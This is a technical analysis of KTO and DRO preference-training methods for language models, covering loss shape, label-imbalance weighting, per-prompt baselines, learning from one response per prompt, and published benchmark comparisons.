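Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the shape of KTO's value function using the same model and data as in the test without a reference point. One variant replaced σ with log σ, which makes the function concave everywhere. The other replaced σ with a straight line, which they call risk-neutral.

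| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO (sigmoid) | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Concave | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Risk-neutral | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

The concave version of KTO scores 11.0 points lower than standard KTO on GSM8K and 9.4 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. Both drops are more than twice those from removing the reference point. The concave version is cross-entropy with KTO's reference point, so comparing it with KTO directly tests two of the three targets. Its scores are close to DPO's. However, Jung and colleagues found that BCO, which uses the same curve with a different shift, usually did better than KTO. Also, log σ is twice as steep as σ at the reference point, so training may have taken larger steps with the concave version at the same learning rate, depending on the optimiser.

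With a straight line, a thumbs-down response gets the same downward push however unlikely it has become, and the loss has no lower limit. That could explain the drop to 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, but the same model scored above its starting point on the other two benchmarks. It may have stopped giving answers in the format BIG-Bench Hard requires, though there is no way to confirm this from the scores.

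Changing the weights also affected the BIG-Bench Hard score. With λ_U fixed at 1, lowering λ_D to 0.5, which raises the approval threshold to 67%, reduced the score to 30.5. Raising λ_D to 2, which lowers the threshold to 33%, reduced the score to 45.3. The labels were balanced because they came from split pairs, so correcting for skewed data does not explain these drops.

### Separating the baseline from the loss

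A direct comparison of KTO and DRO changes the baseline, the target and the shape of the loss at once. If DRO performs better, the reason may be its value network or its squared error. The comparison by Richemond and colleagues also gave the methods different information. DRO trained on UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO trained only on whether each score was above or below its batch average.

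They also treated KTO's β and DRO's τ as the same setting, trying 0.1, 1 and 5 for each. But τ determines how far DRO's target lies from the reference policy, whereas β doesn't affect KTO's approval threshold and mainly controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as a response moves away from the reference point. KTO did best with β at 5, where a response one unit from that point has lost 97% of its gradient weight.

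Measuring the effect of the baseline requires holding the loss fixed. Jindal and colleagues did this when they kept KTO's sigmoid and added the batch mean. Richemond and colleagues did it once within DRO, training a 770-million-parameter policy for 10,000 steps with either a single value for the whole batch or multiple values. The single-value version won 72.1% of comparisons against the starting model, and the multiple-value version won 76.6%. The multiple-value version also won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two. This is the closest evidence that a more detailed baseline helps, but the paper at one point describes the alternative to a single value as one value per token, so the gain may not come entirely from differences between prompts. The result is also weak evidence about KTO, because KTO's updates keep their direction when the reference point is wrong. Testing whether a more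 detailed baseline helps KTO would require training it with a separate KL estimate for each prompt.

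## Imbalanced labels

In KTO, each thumbs-up raises the probability of the response it labels, and each thumbs-down lowers it. Training on a log with ten thumbs-down for each thumbs-up therefore mostly lowers probabilities, unless the developer gives the rarer label more weight. DRO has no such weights, because an accurate baseline balances the two labels within each prompt.

### Setting KTO's weights

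Write n_D and n_U for the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2

With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down and λ_U = 1, this puts λ_D between 10 and 15. With the proportions reversed and λ_D = 1, it puts λ_U between 6.7 and 10. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a narrower range of 1 to 4/3 and advises raising the weight of the rarer label.

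The range comes from experiments rather than theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three public preference collections (SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant), whichever label was rarer, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. They suggest that ratios above 1 often help because most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they think a ratio below 1 may work better.

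Their test of different λ_D values on UltraFeedback supports this range less strongly. The labels were balanced and λ_U was 1, so the weighted ratio equaled λ_D.

| λ_D | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 57.4 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 58.1 |

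A ratio of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, scores 7.2 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard than a ratio of 1. It also scores lower than a ratio of 0.75, which is outside the range. The gain at 1.33 on HumanEval amounts to about three of its 164 problems. Developers should probably treat the range as a starting point for tuning.

The weights also balance the labels only on average. Hugging Face recommends an effective batch size between 8 and 32. If one rating in eleven is a thumbs-up, 47% of random batches of 8 and 5% of random batches of 32 contain no thumbs-up. Some training steps then only lower the probability of responses rated thumbs-down, while in others each thumbs-up counts more than ten times as much as a thumbs-down. A mislabelled thumbs-up gets the same large weight.

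A steadier reference point, such as the one Ma and colleagues propose for BCO, doesn't remove the need to weight the two labels. At the start of training every log ratio is zero, so every rating has an equally strong effect and the more common label determines the overall direction.

### Discarding one label

To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B on split preference pairs after randomly discarding increasing shares of the thumbs-up responses. In the most extreme case, they kept 10% of the thumbs-up responses and all the thumbs-down ones. They weighted thumbs-up responses by λ_D = 13.33 and thumbs-down responses by λ_U = 1, for a weighted ratio of 4:3. KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs, with only 55% as many responses.

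DPO was a fairly weak baseline here. On the full data, KTO already beat DPO at this model size when both were run without prior fine-tuning, and in the group's comparison of earlier methods, preference training added almost nothing to fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The test shows that KTO can lose most of its positive examples and still beat DPO, but it is weaker evidence of how much KTO's own performance drops. The group also reports no run with equal weights on the reduced data, so we don't know how much of the result is due to the weights.

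Jindal and colleagues ran a similar test with ELBO-KTO, their version of KTO for diffusion language models. They started with about 13,500 ratings, discarded some of either the thumbs-up or the thumbs-down examples, and gave the two labels equal total weight (λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U). The win rate against the original model rose with more examples of either label, but removing thumbs-up examples lowered it much more than removing thumbs-down examples.

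Both labels had the same total weight in every run, so the weights can't explain this difference. Jindal and colleagues connect it to Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that good examples matter more. This is probably because a thumbs-up identifies a response the model should make more likely, while a thumbs-down rules out only one of many possible responses and doesn't show which others should become more likely. Raising the weight of the few remaining thumbs-up responses can't replace the variety of the discarded ones. ELBO-KTO's batch-mean baseline also drifts towards the more common label, but it does so whichever label is rare, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference.

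### How DRO balances the labels

In DRO, the reward part of the policy's update pushes a response's log probability with weight r − V(x). Take rewards of 1 and 0, and let p be the share of a prompt's ratings that are thumbs-up. Before training, all log ratios are zero, so the penalty contributes nothing and the value of V(x) that fits best is p. Each thumbs-up then has weight 1 − p and each thumbs-down has weight −p. Over n ratings,

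total upward push = np × (1 − p)

total downward push = n(1 − p) × p

If p is the approval rate, and each thumbs-up has a weight of 1 − p and each thumbs-down a weight of p, the total upward and downward pushes are equal for any p. For example, with 100 ratings and 10% approval, ten thumbs-up with a weight of 0.9 give an upward push of 9, and ninety thumbs-down with a weight of 0.1 give a downward push of 9. The policy still learns because the upward and downward pushes apply to different responses.

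The balance also holds during training. For any policy, the best V(x) makes the prompt's residuals average zero, so the pushes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on that prompt still cancel in total when we count the penalty as part of each push. This requires the value network to have learned the best V(x) for that prompt.

KTO's weights do something similar with one number for the whole dataset. Let p̄ be the overall share of thumbs-up. The choice λ_D = 1 − p̄ and λ_U = p̄ satisfies λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U, and the average push on a response with approval q is then proportional to

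q(1 − p̄) − (1 − q)p̄ = q − p̄

Balanced weights move KTO's approval threshold from 50% to the average approval in the data. At the start of training, KTO's updates with these weights are proportional to those DRO would make with the shared baseline p̄.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) studies the simple update that weights each response by its reward minus a constant, called the baseline. It finds that when the data come from an older policy, the baseline mainly sets the balance between good and bad examples. For example, if rewards are 1 and −1 and 10% of the examples are good, lowering the baseline from 0 to −0.8 changes the weights to 1.8 and −0.2. This raises the good examples' share of the total absolute weight from 10% to 50%. The paper's experiments on mathematics problems also suggest that the average reward alone isn't enough to choose the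 best baseline.

Richemond and colleagues report no experiment with imbalanced labels, so the case for DRO's automatic balance rests on the algebra. Their preprocessing would provide part of that balance even before the value network is trained. They rescale rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1. If 10% of labels were 1 and the rest were 0, the 1s would become 3 and the 0s about −0.33. For every 100 ratings, the positive ones would then sum to 30 and the negative ones to −30.

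Their comparison with KTO also doesn't test the λ weights. They left KTO's loss unweighted, arguing that using the batch average as the cutoff for a thumbs-up already compensates for imbalance. It doesn't always, since a batch with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4, which gives three thumbs-up and one thumbs-down.

Another method provides some evidence for this kind of centring. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* subtracts the average rating from each rating, so that the scores add to zero, and reports that training with one thumbs-up per hundred thumbs-down worked about as well as training on balanced labels. The method also changes how the loss keeps the policy near the reference, so centring may not fully explain the result.

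### Balanced overall, imbalanced by prompt

An overall count can hide the imbalance that matters. Suppose a log has 100 ratings on easy prompts, 90 of them thumbs-up, and 100 ratings on hard prompts, 10 of them thumbs-up. There are 100 ratings of each kind in total, so equal weights satisfy KTO's rule and the overall approval rate is 0.5. These are the total pushes at the start of training:

| Prompts | Baseline | Upward push | Downward push | Net push |
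|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Shared, 0.5 | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | +40 |
| Hard | Shared, 0.5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | −40 |
| Easy | Per prompt, 0.9 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 0 |
| Hard | Per prompt, 0.1 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 0 |

With the shared baseline, the model gets a strong signal that responses to easy prompts are good and responses to hard prompts are bad. The model can't act on this signal because it doesn't choose its prompts. It needs to learn which responses to a given prompt are better than others, and the per-prompt baseline leaves only that part of the signal.

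KTO with equal weights has the same net pushes as the shared baseline, apart from a constant factor. Computing an exact KL divergence for each prompt wouldn't change this at the start of training, when every divergence is zero. Changing λ_D and λ_U doesn't help, since any change that reduces the net push on one group increases it on the other. BCO's prompt weights balance each group, but they give the easy prompts nine times the total weight of the hard ones, while DRO gives both groups the same total weight.

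### When the net push does harm

In this example, the shared baseline adds a push of +0.4 to each rating on an easy prompt and −0.4 to each rating on a hard prompt, whichever response the user rated. As with any baseline, this push cancels on average if the logged responses came from the current policy.

The cancellation is only an average, so the common push still adds noise. If the size of a response's gradient doesn't depend on its label, the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared weight. With the shared baseline, every weight is 0.5 or −0.5, so the average square is 0.25. With the per-prompt baseline it is

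0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

A developer using the shared baseline would need about 2.8 times as many ratings to get the noise down to the same level.

Once the policy has moved away from the model that generated the log, the common push no longer cancels and biases training. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, in the simple update they study, a baseline of c adds −c × KL(μ ‖ π) to the loss, where μ is the behaviour policy and π is the policy being trained. A negative c therefore pulls the policy towards the logged responses, and a positive c pushes it away from them. Using a baseline of 0.5 on an easy prompt with an approval rate of 0.9 is the same as adding a baseline of −0.4, which gives the policy an extra pull towards imitating the log. On a hard prompt with an approval rate of 0.1, the added baseline is +0.4, which pushes the policy away from the log.

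For example, suppose a prompt has two responses that appear equally often in the log, and the policy now gives A a probability of 0.7. A unit push on A raises its logit by 0.3 and a unit push on B lowers it by 0.7, so the common push on an easy prompt changes A's logit by

0.4 × (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7) = −0.08

which moves A back towards 0.5. On a hard prompt the change is +0.08, which moves A further from 0.5 even if A is the worse response. At a probability of 0.9 this push doubles to 0.16, so an early mistake on a hard prompt can feed itself. DRO's squared penalty limits the damage, and KTO's sigmoid weakens the push as the log ratios grow. The same effect contributes to KTO's different results on the easy and hard prompts in the previous section.

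If another model generated the logged responses, the common push biases training from the first step. This happens frequently with public datasets, which often contain responses from several models.

### Missing ratings and poor responses

A log can have ten thumbs-down for each thumbs-up because most satisfied users leave no rating, or because most responses are poor. Reweighting has a different effect in each case.

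Suppose first that 90% of thumbs-up ratings are missing at random. A response with true approval q then appears to have approval

0.1q / (0.1q + 1 − q)

With equal weights, KTO pushes a response down if its apparent approval is below 50%, which corresponds to a true approval of 91%, so it would push down responses that 80% or 90% of users like. Setting λ_D = 10 makes each remaining thumbs-up count as the ten that users would have given, which returns the threshold to a true approval of 50%. With λ_D = 13.33, the threshold is 43%. The Llama-7B test created its imbalance this way, so the weights were the right correction.

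DRO's baseline doesn't repair this kind of gap. Take the two prompts from the earlier comparison of KTO and DRO, each with responses A and B that are 30 points apart:

| Prompt | True approval of A and B | Apparent approval | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% and 60% | 47% and 13% | 34 points |
| Hard | 40% and 10% | 6% and 1% | 5 points |

V(x) adjusts to the lower approval on both prompts, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still have equal influence. But the gap between A and B on the hard prompt has almost disappeared. If A and B start equally likely and τ = 1, DRO would give A a final probability of 58% on the easy prompt and 51% on the hard one, instead of 57% on both. A developer who knew how many ratings were missing could fix this by counting each thumbs-up record ten times in DRO's loss, which amounts to using KTO's class weights.

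Now suppose that no ratings are missing and users dislike ten responses in eleven. With λ_D = 13.33, KTO's threshold falls to 7% approval, so KTO raises the probability of a response that nine users in ten dislike. That response is slightly better than average for this model, and moving towards it may be sensible if the prompt has no better response. But if another response to the same prompt has 50% approval, KTO raises the probability of both. With equal weights, KTO would lower the probability of nearly everything in the log and shift it to responses nobody has rated.

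Real logs usually mix the two causes. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* uses default rating rates of 7% for satisfied users and 17.5% for dissatisfied ones. At those rates, if only a fifth of responses are good, 1.4% of interactions end in a thumbs-up and 14% in a thumbs-down, again a ratio of one to ten. KTO's rule would set λ_D between 10 and 15, but correcting for the missing ratings requires only 2.5. The rest of the imbalance reflects the model's actual quality, and the rule removes that information too. A developer can't separate the two causes from the log alone, but could estimate how much each contributes by paying annotators to rate a random sample of responses.

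### Clicks on a phone assistant

*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) trained a model with KTO on click logs from Xiaobu, OPPO's phone assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. After each Xiaobu answer, the model suggests several follow-up requests. A set of suggestions is a positive example if the user clicked any of them and a negative example otherwise.

Here the imbalance depends on the user as well as the prompt. Three-quarters of users click on less than 7% of suggestions, while some click on most of them. A missed click from someone who hardly ever clicks says little about the suggestions. Luo and colleagues therefore weight each example by the user's past click rate:

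weight of a click = 1 − 0.25 × tanh((click rate − 0.07) / s)

weight of a non-click = 1 + 0.25 × tanh((click rate − 0.07) / s)

where s measures the spread of click rates across users. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25.

These weights have the same kind of effect as a separate baseline for each user, but a much weaker one. For a user who clicks 2% of the time, a baseline equal to that rate would give a click 49 times the weight of a non-click. With ToolRec's user weights, the ratio is at most 1.67.

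ToolRec also gives each suggestion a second weight. Suggestions that trigger a phone function, such as clearing storage, get a weight of up to 2.25 if clicked and zero if not. Other suggestions get a weight of 1. The final weight is the larger of the user weight and the second weight for a click, and the smaller of the two for a non-click. A frequent clicker's clicks therefore never count for less than 1, and their non-clicks never count for more than 1, though the paper doesn't discuss this. In the combined formula, the user weights only affect people who click less than 7% of the time.

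Luo and colleagues tested the models on live traffic for a week in April 2026, giving each model 5% of users' requests. They also compared click rates for users with high and low past click rates.

| Model | All users | Frequent clickers | Infrequent clickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | 30.95% | 83.30% | 9.39% |
| Fine-tuning | 30.98% | 83.20% | 9.38% |
| Plain KTO | 31.67% | 84.17% | 9.04% |
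| ToolRec | 31.98% | 83.58% | 9.45% |

Plain KTO raised the click rate among frequent clickers and lowered it among infrequent ones. This fits the idea that frequent clickers supply most of the positive examples and pull the model towards their own tastes. ToolRec recovered the loss among infrequent clickers but lost some of KTO's gain among frequent ones. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the user weights, because ToolRec also changed the weights on phone functions.

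In a second live test, user weights alone raised the click rate from plain KTO's 30.51% to 30.90%, and a simpler version of the function weights alone raised it to 30.80%. The full method reached 32.26%. Part of that improvement comes from an imbalance that Luo and colleagues created deliberately. They gave unclicked suggestions of phone functions zero weight, so KTO trains only on positive examples of these functions and always makes them more likely. Phone functions' share of suggestions rose by 1.44% relative to the original model.

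## Learning from one response per prompt

Production logs rarely contain the same prompt twice, so DRO's value network is usually trained on only one rating per prompt. Any other information about a prompt's baseline, V(x), must come from other prompts. KTO avoids this difficulty because it never estimates a baseline for an individual prompt.

### One rating, two unknowns

Each record gives DRO one equation, r = V(x) + τ × log ratio, and training can change both V(x) and the log ratio. The value network can therefore satisfy the equation on its own by memorising the rating. For example, the loss is zero if the policy is still identical to the reference policy and V(x) is 1 for every prompt whose response got a thumbs-up and 0 for every other prompt.

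The requirement that probabilities add to one hardly narrows this down, because the rest of the probability belongs to responses that nobody logged. If a 100-token response has a log probability of −69.3, as in the earlier RPO example, its log ratio can be anything up to 69.3 without pushing its probability above 1.

Theorem 1 of Richemond and colleagues shows that π* and V* are the only minimum of a loss averaged over every response the behaviour policy can write. A log contains only a finite sample of those responses, here one per prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out memorisation. Reinforcement learning has the same problem more generally. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that on finite data, infinitely many suboptimal solutions can satisfy the Bellman equation, the consistency condition between rewards and values.

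Which solution training reaches then depends on details that have nothing to do with the ratings. Suppose that prompts are so different that training on one never affects another, and that V(x) starts at 0.5 everywhere. With τ = 1 and plain gradient descent, both networks move in proportion to the same residual until it reaches zero. For a thumbs-up, they end here:

| Value network's learning rate relative to the policy's | Final V(x) | Final log ratio |
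|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.083 |

All three rows have zero loss. A thumbs-down gives the same log ratios with the opposite sign. The policy therefore learns something in this case, but its final log ratio is proportional to r − 0.5, the rating minus the value network's starting output. Without generalisation, DRO behaves like a method with one shared baseline, but requires a second network that only makes the updates smaller.

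### What four responses add

Now suppose the log has four responses to a prompt, one with a thumbs-up and three with a thumbs-down. V(x) can't equal both 1 and 0, so if the policy doesn't change, the best V(x) is 0.25 and the loss is 0.094. At τ = 1, the loss reaches zero only if the log ratio of the liked response is exactly 1 higher than that of each of the other three.

The four ratings determine these differences but not the overall level of the log ratios, because raising all four log ratios by 0.3 and lowering V(x) by 0.3 fits the data equally well. Repeated prompts therefore give DRO much the same information that DPO gets from pairs, but DRO still needs generalisation to find V*(x).

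Even the differences disappear when all the ratings agree. If each response has an independent 90% chance of a thumbs-up, four responses all get the same label 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% at 50% approval. DRO's published tests used UltraFeedback's numerical scores, which helped because finer scores tie less often.

Knowing the baseline in advance also solves the problem, since it leaves one equation with one unknown. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) train on individual responses this way in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They replace rewards with quantiles, for which Z(x) has a known formula. They show that a usable estimate of Z(x) from raw rewards takes about 10^40 samples when the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and τ = 0.1.

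Z(x) is easier to estimate from thumbs ratings because they have no extreme values. Estimating it to within 10% would take about 21 reference responses to a prompt at τ = 1 and 50% approval, and about 9,800 at τ = 0.1 and 1% approval. Both are far more than the one response per prompt in the log.

### Borrowing from similar prompts

A natural reply to the identification problem is that neural networks generalise across similar prompts. A log might contain 100 similar tax questions, each with a different answer, and 60 of those answers might have a thumbs-up. A value network that outputs about 0.6 for all the questions gives each liked answer a residual of 0.4 and each disliked answer −0.6. Training can then contrast liked and disliked answers across prompts, even though each prompt has only one answer, and the policy can learn what the better tax answers have in common.

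This requires similar-looking prompts to have similar values of V*(x), and there must be enough of them. At 60% approval, the standard error of an average is about 5 percentage points over 100 ratings and about 24 over four. The value network must also learn the average for such prompts before it learns each individual rating, and the policy must transfer what it learns from one tax question to the next.

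Some evidence suggests that a model can predict approval from prompts that never repeat. BCO's regressions did so on UltraFeedback data with at most one response per prompt, well enough for the prompt weights to improve training. But they had far less capacity to memorise than a value network the size of the policy.

The closest theory concerns offline contextual bandits, problems in which a log records one action and its reward for each situation. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) studies models large enough to fit every record exactly. It finds that predicting each action's reward and then choosing the action with the highest prediction works about as well as ordinary supervised learning. Training a policy directly on the logged rewards does worse, because the result depends on which action the log happened to record.

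They call an objective *action-stable* if a single prediction is optimal whichever action the log contains. For the policy objectives they study, a baseline achieves this only if it is below the best action's reward and above every other action's reward. Learning such a baseline is in general as hard as learning the reward of every action.

The image-classification experiment is an exception. Only one of the ten labels is correct, so any constant baseline between 0 and 1 separates it from the rest. Changing the baseline from −0.1 to 0.1 made the objective stable and greatly reduced the error caused by seeing only one action. Shared baselines can therefore look better on tasks with one right answer than they would in open-ended chat, where many responses are acceptable.

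When V(x) is correct, the same policy gives DRO zero squared error whichever response is logged. In the running two-response example, that policy has probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If V(x) is fixed at 1 instead, the error is zero for A's record when A has probability 0.5, and for B's record when B has probability 0.184. These probabilities don't add to one, so no policy fits both records, and the learned policy depends on which response was logged. An accurate baseline is therefore especially valuable when each prompt has only one response, but that is also when it is hardest to learn.

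KTO also has this problem. Its loss for a thumbs-up is lowest when the policy gives that response all the probability, so no single policy can minimise the loss for two good responses to the same prompt. KTO's flattening sigmoid and limited training keep the policy from reaching this extreme, but KTO also relies on the policy to generalise.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for predicting rewards, but it doesn't carry over to language models because it includes a factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives any action. For the 100-token response above, that factor is about 10^15. More recently, *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies how to choose the best of several candidate responses to a new prompt. Its analysis assumes several responses to each training prompt and leaves open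 which kinds of reward can be learned from one response per prompt.

### How to keep the value network from memorising

If no prompt repeats in the log, memorisation can affect the policy's update only from the second pass onward. DRO computes a record's residual before updating on that record, so V(x) during the first pass is always a prediction from other prompts. A company with a large log can avoid the problem by stopping after one pass.

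Those who need more passes could use cross-fitting, which means dividing the log in half, training a value network on each half, and using each network only for the prompts it hasn't seen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that without cross-fitting, a sufficiently large model's reward predictions equal the logged rewards. They are discussing predictions for each action, but the same is true of V(x) when each prompt has one response.

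Starting with a trained value network might help too. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, policies that had learned by imitation quickly got worse when training continued with a randomly initialised value network. Training both the policy and value networks beforehand prevented the decline. The paper suggests this narrows the range of solutions the later training can reach. For DRO, the equivalent would be fitting V(x) to the ratings first and stopping when its predictions on held-out prompts no longer improve.

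### DRO's own ablations

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback records, in which prompts could recur. The public collection has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. If they used all of it, their default of 40,000 steps with 32 records each amounts to about five passes through the data. Their experiments show how the value network behaves when it can train on several responses to the same prompt.

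The earlier comparison of a single value with multiple values was part of an experiment that also tested a shared network for the policy and the value function. Training lasted 10,000 steps, a little over one pass. These are the win rates against the starting model:

| | Single value | Multiple values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Separating the networks matters much more than the number of values. It adds 14.5 points with a single value and 21.1 with multiple values. With a shared network, multiple values did slightly worse than one. In the shared version, the policy's logits also served as the value outputs, so learning to predict ratings interfered directly with the policy.

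A design between these two avoids training a second full network. In their offline PPO runs, Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that training the policy's weights on the value loss hurt performance. They gave the value function a small three-layer head on top of the policy and blocked its gradient from reaching the policy. Richemond and colleagues don't report trying this with DRO. A small head might also memorise less than a second full network, although it would still read features from a large one.

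The 4.5-point gain from multiple values isn't clear evidence for a baseline that varies by prompt, because the paper's main text contrasts a single value with a value per token. The appendix instead describes the single-value version as a V that doesn't depend on the state, which suggests one number for all prompts.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) presents OREO, which also trains a separate value network with a squared error, but at every token. The value at each token should equal the remaining reward minus the scaled log ratios of the tokens still to come. A 100-token response therefore gives 100 equations with 200 unknowns, a value and a log ratio for each token. Setting every value to the final reward and leaving the policy unchanged still solves all the equations, so using a value for each token doesn't remove the identification problem.

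The learning-rate tests mentioned earlier also bear on memorisation:

| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Value network only | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

In the second row, the policy's learning rate stays at 1 × 10⁻⁴, while the value network's rises from a tenth of that to five times that. If the value network were memorising ratings, training it faster should leave less for the policy to learn, as in the earlier calculation. Instead, the win rate rises slightly. This is mild evidence against harmful memorisation on UltraFeedback, but having four scores per prompt already makes memorisation difficult there. The result could easily be different with one response per prompt.

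Later tests by Faye and colleagues on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B found that DRO moved the policy too far from the starting model, with KL divergence growing strongly during training. Memorised baselines would have the opposite effect, so a more likely cause is the learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴. That rate is the default for DRO's much smaller T5 models and is 20 times the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO. These runs also used several responses per prompt.

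Faye and colleagues reduced the number of responses per prompt, but only for RPO, their own method, which amounts to imitation when a prompt has one response. Keeping 25% of the responses, or about one per prompt, lowered RPO's win rate against a fine-tuned model by 2.8 to 3.8 points, with GPT-4o as the judge. Oddly, on all six models, keeping 75% of the responses gave a higher win rate than keeping all of them, so differences of this size may not mean much. KTO clearly doesn't require several responses per prompt, since its mismatched pairs only need two different prompts in a microbatch, although Faye and colleagues state that both KTO and DRO do.

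### KTO with one response per prompt

To test learning from one response per prompt, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the Zephyr model from their earlier ablations for one pass over UltraFeedback pairs, keeping only the preferred or the rejected response to each prompt. This halved the data.

| Benchmark | DPO, pairs | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
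| BIG-Bench Hard | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO loses 3.5 points on GSM8K, about seven questions if the evaluation used 200, but stays 10 points ahead of DPO. A large gain on TydiQA almost makes up for the losses elsewhere. The losses may come from having half as many examples rather than from separating the pairs. A run with both responses to half of the prompts would have helped show which.

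The test was repeated with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 63.1%, between the earlier figures of 65.2% for KTO on all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 3.6 points either way, so these results don't establish that one-response KTO beats DPO. They do show that KTO can train on 28% of the data, with no prompt repeated, without a large drop in quality.

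A shared reference point should do worst when some prompts look easier than others, and neither test covers that condition. Both tests keep only one response per prompt, but the labels still come from split preference pairs. If the kept response is chosen at random, no prompt looks easier than any other, as in the earlier test without a reference point.

### An experiment that would decide the point

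Neither DRO's tests nor KTO's compare a learned baseline with a shared one on data where each prompt appears only once and each response is rated independently. Mathematics problems would suit a first test because they vary widely in difficulty and an automatic checker can rate any number of responses. Researchers could use one model to generate two datasets of equal size, one with four responses to each of 10,000 problems and the other with one response to each of 40,000.

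They would then train with DRO on each log, using three baselines: a value network, a single trained constant, and a nearly exact V*(x) estimated from 64 new responses per problem. At τ = 1 and 50% success, 64 responses give V*(x) with a standard error of about 0.06. The gap between the results with the constant and with the estimated V*(x) would show how much an accurate baseline for each prompt helps. The value network's result would show how much of that gain a developer can get without the extra sampling.

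If the value network achieves most of the gain on both logs, it generalises well enough across prompts. If it does so only on the log with four responses per problem, DRO's baseline depends on repeated prompts. Comparing V(x) with V*(x) on training and held-out problems, after one pass and after five for each version, would show whether memorisation is the reason.

The same logs could also be used to test KTO with a separate KL estimate for each problem, as suggested earlier. Chat would need its own test with human ratings, since predicting from a chat prompt whether the user will like the answer may be much harder than predicting from a mathematics problem whether the model will solve it.

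## What the published comparisons show

Richemond and colleagues introduced DRO and found that it outperformed KTO in a direct comparison. Two later studies, which each proposed a new method, used DRO and KTO as baselines and got less consistent results. All three studies trained KTO with settings far from those its authors recommend.

### DRO's own test

Richemond and colleagues trained two Google models, T5-Large with 770 million parameters and T5-XL with 3 billion. In T5 models, one half of the network reads the prompt and the other half writes the response. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, and these versions served as the reference policy. The researchers trained each size on UltraFeedback with DRO-V and with KTO, then had PaLM 2, another Google model, choose the better of two responses on five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

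| Comparison | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

KTO won 36.6% of its direct comparisons with DRO-V on T5-Large and 42.5% on T5-XL. DRO-V's win rate over KTO varied by only about one point across the five sets of prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain DRO-V's lead. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

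The direct comparisons between DRO-V and KTO agree fairly well with each method's results against the starting model. On T5-Large, the odds of beating the starting model are 3.74 for DRO-V and 2.08 for KTO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of these odds implies that DRO-V would beat KTO 64.3% of the time, close to the measured 63.4%. For T5-XL, the same calculation gives 55.1%, against a measured 57.5%.

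DRO's lead over KTO is much smaller on the larger model, T5-XL, falling from 11.4 points to 3.3 when both methods are measured against the starting model. KTO may catch up as models grow, but T5-XL also trained for half as many steps, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers few tasks and small models.

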